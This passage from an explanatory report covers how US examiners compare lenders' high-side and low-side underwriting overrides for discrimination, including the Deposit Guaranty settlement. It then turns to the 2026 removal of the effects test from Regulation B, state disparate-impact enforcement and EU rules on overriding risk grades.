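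The OCC counts a denial as a high-side override only if the applicant met the score cutoff and every other rule that the bank applies systematically. The mortgage counts for 2018 and 2019 use a broader definition. If an engine approves an applicant but the lender denies the loan under an overlay requiring two months of savings, the denial is an override in the mortgage counts but not in an OCC examination. An examiner's count should therefore be closer to the number of cases in which a person exercised judgement.

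### Comparing the files

Before reading individual files, OCC examiners consult the agency's specialists about a preliminary statistical analysis, which shows whether the bank used overrides at similar rates for each group and applied them consistently to similar applicants. If the pattern looks worrying, the OCC may build a full statistical model, which replaces the manual comparison of files. Manual comparison is usually enough when the bank has simple guidelines, documents its decisions well and doesn't handle a very large number of applications.

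Here is how a manual comparison would work at an invented lender with a cutoff score of 200.

| File | Applicant | Score | Decision | Relevant fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | White | 186 | Approved (low-side override) | Ten years in the same job |
| B | Black | 191 | Denied | Eleven years in the same job |
| C | Black | 192 | Denied | Two job changes in the past year |
| D | Black | 181 | Denied | Twelve years in the same job |
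| E | Black | 207 | Denied (high-side override) | Two recent late payments |
| F | White | 204 | Approved | Two recent late payments |
| G | White | 221 | Approved | Two recent late payments |

For low-side overrides, the examiner starts with A, the lowest-scoring White applicant who got an exception. The lender approved A, who scored 186, because of a long time in one job. The examiner then looks for Black applicants whom the lender refused even though they scored at least 186 and the same reason applied to them. B meets both conditions. C scored high enough but lacked the job history, and D scored lower than A.

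For high-side overrides, the examiner starts with E, the highest-scoring Black applicant whom the lender refused despite a passing score. The lender's reason was two late payments. The examiner then looks for White applicants with the same problem who scored no higher than 207 but got the loan. F meets these criteria. G scored higher, which could justify the different result.

These matches are the start of an inquiry. The lender might explain the difference in treatment by showing, for example, that B's payslips contradicted the income on the application. The examiner records the explanation and decides whether the difference broke the law.

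This method can produce suspicious matches even at a lender that is merely inconsistent. Suppose 20 White and 20 Black applicants all score 190 and have long job histories, and an underwriter approves half of each group roughly at random. The examiner will find ten refused Black applicants who match approved White ones, but will miss the ten refused White applicants who match approved Black ones, because the procedure doesn't search for them. The preliminary analysis of proportions helps distinguish this lender from one that favours White applicants, though the inconsistent lender will still struggle to explain any of its refusals.

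The OCC separately checks how staff treat applicants before scoring. Examiners select 50 denied minority applicants who scored just below the cutoff and 50 approved White applicants who scored just above it. They then compare how staff described each applicant's qualifications and how much help staff gave. If staff helped White applicants score above the cutoff, the evidence should be in the approved applicants' files.

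A lender that runs these comparisons itself may have to show the results to its supervisor. The law protects a "self-test" that creates new information, such as sending trained testers to pose as applicants, but not a "self-evaluation" based on existing loan files, and OCC examiners may ask for the results of a self-evaluation. An internal report on overrides by race is normally a self-evaluation, so a lender that finds an unexplained gap and ignores it has created evidence against itself. Not running the comparison is hardly safer, because the examiner can run it from the same files.

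### The Deposit Guaranty case

*United States v. Deposit Guaranty National Bank* (1999) shows how these comparisons can lead to a lawsuit. The bank, based in Jackson, Mississippi, also operated in Louisiana and Arkansas. According to the Justice Department's *Complaint*, it used a custom credit score for about two-thirds of its home improvement loan applications. Loan officers in the branches had broad discretion to refuse applicants who passed and approve applicants who failed.

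OCC examiners began investigating in January 1997. They found that individual loan officers had made many decisions that contradicted the scores, without approval from a central office. The officers applied their criteria inconsistently and documented them poorly, and the bank didn't monitor them adequately. The OCC referred the case to the Justice Department in January 1999.

From 1995 to 1997, the bank denied 493 of 5,513 White applicants (8.9%) and 830 of 2,597 Black applicants (32.0%). Those figures include the third of applications that the bank did not score, so they don't measure the effect of overrides. The main allegation concerned only scored applications. After the OCC controlled for every neutral underwriting factor the bank used, Black applicants were at least three times as likely to be denied as White applicants. For comparison, the unexplained gap in US mortgage denials in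 2018 and 2019 would make Black applicants about 1.25 times as likely to be denied as White applicants.

The Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* alleges that the bank imposed high-side overrides on Black applicants more often, and granted them low-side overrides less often, than it did for similar White applicants. Neither document gives an override rate for either group, so an outsider can't tell which kind of override did more harm.

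Deposit Guaranty denied the allegations and said non-discriminatory reasons explained the disparities. It settled without admitting liability and paid $3 million into a compensation fund. The parties calculated that amount by assuming an average of $12,000 for each wrongly denied application, which implies about 250 applications.

The settlement also barred the bank from using its old scoring system and underwriting process. By then, First American National Bank had taken over Deposit Guaranty and moved decisions to a central office. The settlement required First American to keep subjective underwriting decisions on home improvement loans away from branch loan officers and to maintain an effective compliance review. First American already had policies that required a second review of every denial, limited the percentage of overrides (the agreement doesn't give the figure), and allowed only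 a few senior managers to override policy.

The Justice Department's *Deposit Guaranty National Bank to Settle Allegations of Lending Discrimination* (1999) describes the case as the department's first alleging discrimination in underwriting based partly on credit scores. The parties settled, so no court ruled on the evidence. The case shows what the government was willing to allege about overrides, but it set no legal standard for how many a lender may make or how well it must document them.

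Bill Lann Lee, the Justice Department's acting civil rights chief, described its approach to overrides in a speech to mortgage lenders, according to American Banker's *Justice Department to Probe Credit Scoring for Signs of Bias*. He said the department became concerned when lenders approved disproportionate numbers of White applicants with failing scores or denied disproportionate numbers of minorities with passing ones. It was more concerned if the lender didn't document its reasons or often listed them as "other". The department had another open investigation into similar overrides at the time of the settlement.

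### Exceptions on price

Staff can also override a lender's pricing policy. The OCC treats a price below the level the policy requires as a low-side override and a price above it as a high-side override. A lender can therefore approve similar applicants equally often but still discriminate through pricing exceptions.

Some mortgage lenders let loan officers reduce the price of a loan to match a competitor's offer. In the autumn 2021 *Supervisory Highlights*, CFPB examiners reported that some of these lenders had violated ECOA by giving such exceptions to Black and female borrowers less often than to similar White and male borrowers. The examiners blamed loan officers who didn't follow the lenders' policies and managers who failed to supervise them. The OCC had found much the same weaknesses at Deposit Guaranty more than 20 years earlier, although the CFPB's findings concerned price rather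 than approval.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

In April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The OCC removed disparate impact from its fair lending handbook that July but kept the checks for disparate treatment, which include comparing overridden files.

The CFPB went further by changing Regulation B, the rule that implements ECOA. Since the 1970s, the rule had recognised an "effects test", under which a lender could be liable for a neutral practice that had an unjustified discriminatory effect. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) removes the test and states that ECOA does not provide for it. The change took effect on 21 July 2026, as GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026) confirms.

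The legal dispute is about how to read ECOA's ban on discrimination "on the basis of" race and other traits. The CFPB argues that these words refer to the lender's reasons, not the results of its actions. It contrasts them with the Fair Housing Act, which forbids lenders and others to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that this wording allows disparate-impact claims. Opponents of the change point to congressional reports from the 1970s indicating that courts applying ECOA could consider the effects of a lender's practices. The Supreme Court has never decided whether ECOA allows disparate-impact claims.

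Two lawsuits challenge the new rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations filed the first in Washington in May 2026. According to the law-firm blog Consumer Finance Monitor, they did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case continues, and the last written arguments are due on 12 January 2027. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development group filed the second in October, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026).

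Disparate treatment through overrides remains unlawful under both ECOA and the Fair Housing Act. In its official commentary on the revised rule, the CFPB says that scoring systems generally treat applicants objectively, but that disparate treatment could occur when a lender combines a score with individual discretion. Lenders also remain liable under ECOA if they design or apply a neutral rule as a proxy, intending to help or harm people because of a protected trait.

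The table shows how the two laws apply to some typical practices in late 2026.

| Practice | ECOA, under the revised Regulation B | Fair Housing Act (home loans only) |
|---|---|---|
| Staff make exceptions for White applicants but not for similar Black applicants | Unlawful | Unlawful |
| Lender adopts an overlay in order to exclude Black applicants | Unlawful | Unlawful |
| Lender applies an overlay equally, but it excludes more Black applicants without sufficient justification | Lawful | Can be unlawful |

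The change gives lenders a reason to replace overrides with overlays. Suppose underwriters often use their discretion to refuse applicants with little savings. An examiner can compare those refusals with approvals of similar White applicants. If the lender instead sets a minimum savings requirement and applies it to everyone, the examiner will find no inconsistency. On a car loan or credit card, the revised Regulation B would allow the requirement even if it excluded far more Black applicants and did little to reduce defaults, unless the lender intended to exclude them. On a mortgage, the lender could still face a disparate-impact claim under the Fair Housing Act.

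An overlay might harm more people than the discretion it replaced, because nobody could make an exception for an applicant with a good explanation. But it would prevent underwriters from applying the requirement only to some groups. Which effect is larger depends on how the underwriters had been using their discretion.

The official texts show what examiners can check, but not how often they now check it. A lender that documents its override process poorly may face less scrutiny than before, even though the law on disparate treatment has not changed.

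### New guidance on models

In April 2026, the OCC withdrew its 1997 scoring guidance and supervisors replaced their broader guidance on models. The OCC and the Federal Reserve had issued the broader guidance in 2011, and the FDIC had adopted it in 2017, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026).

The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. It applies to statistical models and excludes simple rule-based software, so it would cover a statistical scorecard but not a fixed limit on debt-to-income ratios. It also excludes generative AI (systems that produce text or other content) and AI agents, although the agencies plan to ask for public comment on how banks use them.

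National banks no longer have the OCC's 1997 instructions on how to calculate override rates or treat cutoff bands. The fair lending comparisons remain because the OCC has a separate handbook for them. A bank could therefore face fewer questions about whether its overrides produce good loans, but it still has to explain why it made an exception for one applicant and not for a similar one.

### What states still enforce

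States can enforce their own discrimination laws, some of which cover disparate impact. In July 2025, the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a student lender. The state alleged that the company's underwriting models put Black, Hispanic and non-citizen applicants at risk of unfair outcomes. The Fair Housing Act does not cover student loans, so state law matters more for them now that the CFPB has removed the effects test from Regulation B.

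New Jersey has adopted its own disparate-impact rule, which the Mortgage Bankers Association is trying to overturn. The association argues that the rule pushes its members towards race-conscious decisions that federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). Because of state rules like this one, a lender operating in several states may have to test the same overlay under different standards. Some commenters on the CFPB's proposal expected banks to keep their existing compliance programmes for this reason.

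### European rules on rating overrides

European Union banking law requires some banks to monitor overrides for a different purpose, which is to ensure that they hold enough capital, meaning funds from shareholders and certain other investors that can absorb losses. Large banks can get permission to calculate how much capital they need using their own models, which assign each borrower or loan to a risk grade. If staff override these grades with ones that understate the risk, the bank will hold too little capital.

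Article 172 of the EU's Capital Requirements Regulation, adopted in 2013, requires these banks to document when staff may override a model's inputs or outputs and who may approve it. The banks must also record the overrides and analyse how the affected loans perform, including separately for each person responsible. Few staff will have made enough overrides for their individual default rates to be informative, but the requirement makes it possible to trace a pattern of bad overrides to the people responsible.

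Moving a loan to a better grade can substantially reduce the capital a bank must hold. Suppose a bank expects to lose 20% of a €200,000 home loan if the borrower defaults. Under the EU formula, moving the loan from a grade with a 2% default rate to one with a 1% rate reduces the minimum capital from about €6,300 to €4,000, before any additional floors or buffers. If the borrower's true risk is 2%, the bank is about €2,300 short of the capital required for that loan.

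A bank can pass this test of accuracy and fail a fair lending test, or the reverse. If staff upgrade only White borrowers and every upgrade proves deserved, the new grades are accurate. But if equally deserving Black borrowers got no upgrades and paid more as a result, the bank treated them unfairly. If staff instead upgrade weak borrowers of every race at the same rate, a comparison by race would show no disparity, but the bank would be undercapitalised. EU equality law addresses discrimination separately.

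The European rule covers inputs as well as outputs, while US override counts generally cover only outputs. That could help supervisors notice the kind of editing that Berg and colleagues found at a European bank, if the bank keeps every version of the file. But the rule doesn't solve the problem of missing outcomes, so a bank can follow it fully and still not learn whether its high-side overrides were justified.
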